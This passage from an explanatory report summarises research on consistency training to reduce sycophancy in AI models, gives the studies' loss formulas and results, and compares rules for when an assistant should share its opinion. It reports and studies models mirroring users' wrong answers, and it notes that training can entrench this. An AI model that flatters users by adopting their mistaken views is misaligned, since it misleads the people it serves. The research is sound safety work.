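These options work only if the opinion stays the same when the model does see the user's view. Developers can train for this directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of a method called consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a question as if an irrelevant addition weren't there. In the simpler version, which Chua and colleagues had developed earlier, the steps are:

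1. Give the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add a user's preference for a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer when it sees the question with the preference added.
4. Test it on new questions, with and without a user's preference.

In the other version, researchers train the model's internal state instead of its words. They run the plain question and the altered one through the model and compare the states at the end of the prompt, where the wording is identical:

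loss = average of ‖state with the preference − state without it‖²

Training reduces this distance, so that the model processes the question as though the user had said nothing. Before trying this training, the researchers tested the idea on a small model by copying in the states from the plain question while it read the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

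The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer before and after training.

| Model | Before | After training on answers | After training on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

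Accuracy on plain questions changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Using the model's own recorded answers matters, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on answers from the much older GPT-3.5. The method helped least with Gemini, which had the least room to improve.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found a way to improve on fixed answers. They let the model write its own reply to the question with the user's opinion in it. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, then scores each word of the reply:

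difference = log p(word | question with opinion) − log p(word | plain question)

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the difference in log probability is about 1.6, which suggests that the user's opinion made the word more likely. Training pushes these differences towards zero. Across three open models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the new method and to 11.2% with the older one. In one of the models, the older method also cut scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about seven points of their original values.

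Consistency training can make a model worse if its answers to plain questions are already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the 174 runs. Training on internal states raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and training on answers by 10.0.

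This is consistent with Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that usually answered plain questions well. Africa and Mani's models were already often sycophantic even when answering plain questions, and the training reinforced this. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without assistant training but hardly changed in the versions that had it. A developer should therefore reduce sycophancy by other means first, and test again afterwards.

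None of these experiments used contested questions. A developer could extend the method to the city centre question by recording the model's opinion when the user hasn't stated one, then training it to give the same opinion to the supporter and the opponent. But if that opinion is slanted, every user will get the same slanted opinion. The training also doesn't address anchoring.

The developer would also have to choose the additions carefully. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. If the training examples include opponents who mention ambulances, and the target is still the original answer, the model will learn to disregard evidence. Some examples should therefore contain new facts and a revised answer. For the doctorate, the training would have to keep the facts the same but let the recommendation vary with the user's wishes, so the target can't be a single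 recorded answer.

### The rules against the five standards

The table compares the rules on the four standards of autonomy and on accuracy. It assumes that the assistant still mirrors users to some extent. E marks judgements based mainly on experiments, and A marks those based mainly on argument. Even the E judgements are extrapolations, because the experiments tested related situations rather than the rules themselves.

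| Rule | Independence | Reasons | Control | Freedom from manipulation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | Weak for people with no view yet (E) | Good if it explains its opinion (A) | Good (A) | Weak when it knows the user's view (E) | Good when its advice is reliable (E) |
| Uniform reticence | Fair, since its arguments can still steer people (E) | Good only if it challenges both sides (E) | Poor for people who want a verdict (A) | Fair, but silence can pass for approval (E) | Poor on factual questions (A) |
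| User-first, required | Good if people really think first (E) | Fair, since some discount advice after committing (E) | Poor, since a view is the price (A) | Weak, since it creates the cue for mirroring (E) | Mixed (E) |
| User-first, invited | Fair, since people can skip it (A) | As for open sharing (A) | Good (A) | Weak for those who accept (E) | Mixed (A) |
| Unstated-only | Weak, since it speaks when anchoring is likeliest (E) | Fair, since people with a view get arguments but no verdict (A) | Poor (A) | Fair, but it can mirror inferred views (E) | Poor for people who are mistaken (A) |
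| Error-only | Good until the user states a view (A) | One-sided, since only some users hear objections (A) | Poor unless people can also ask (A) | Weak, since silence suggests agreement (A) | Good only where it knows much more than the user (A) |

If an assistant could reliably keep its stance consistent, the manipulation column would change most. Open sharing and the invited form of user-first would no longer be weak there, because the assistant could know the user's view without adopting it. Error-only would catch more mistakes, but that would make the assistant's silence better evidence of agreement and give people more reason to rely on it. Unstated-only would gain almost nothing, since it is meant to cope with an assistant that can't keep its opinion fixed.
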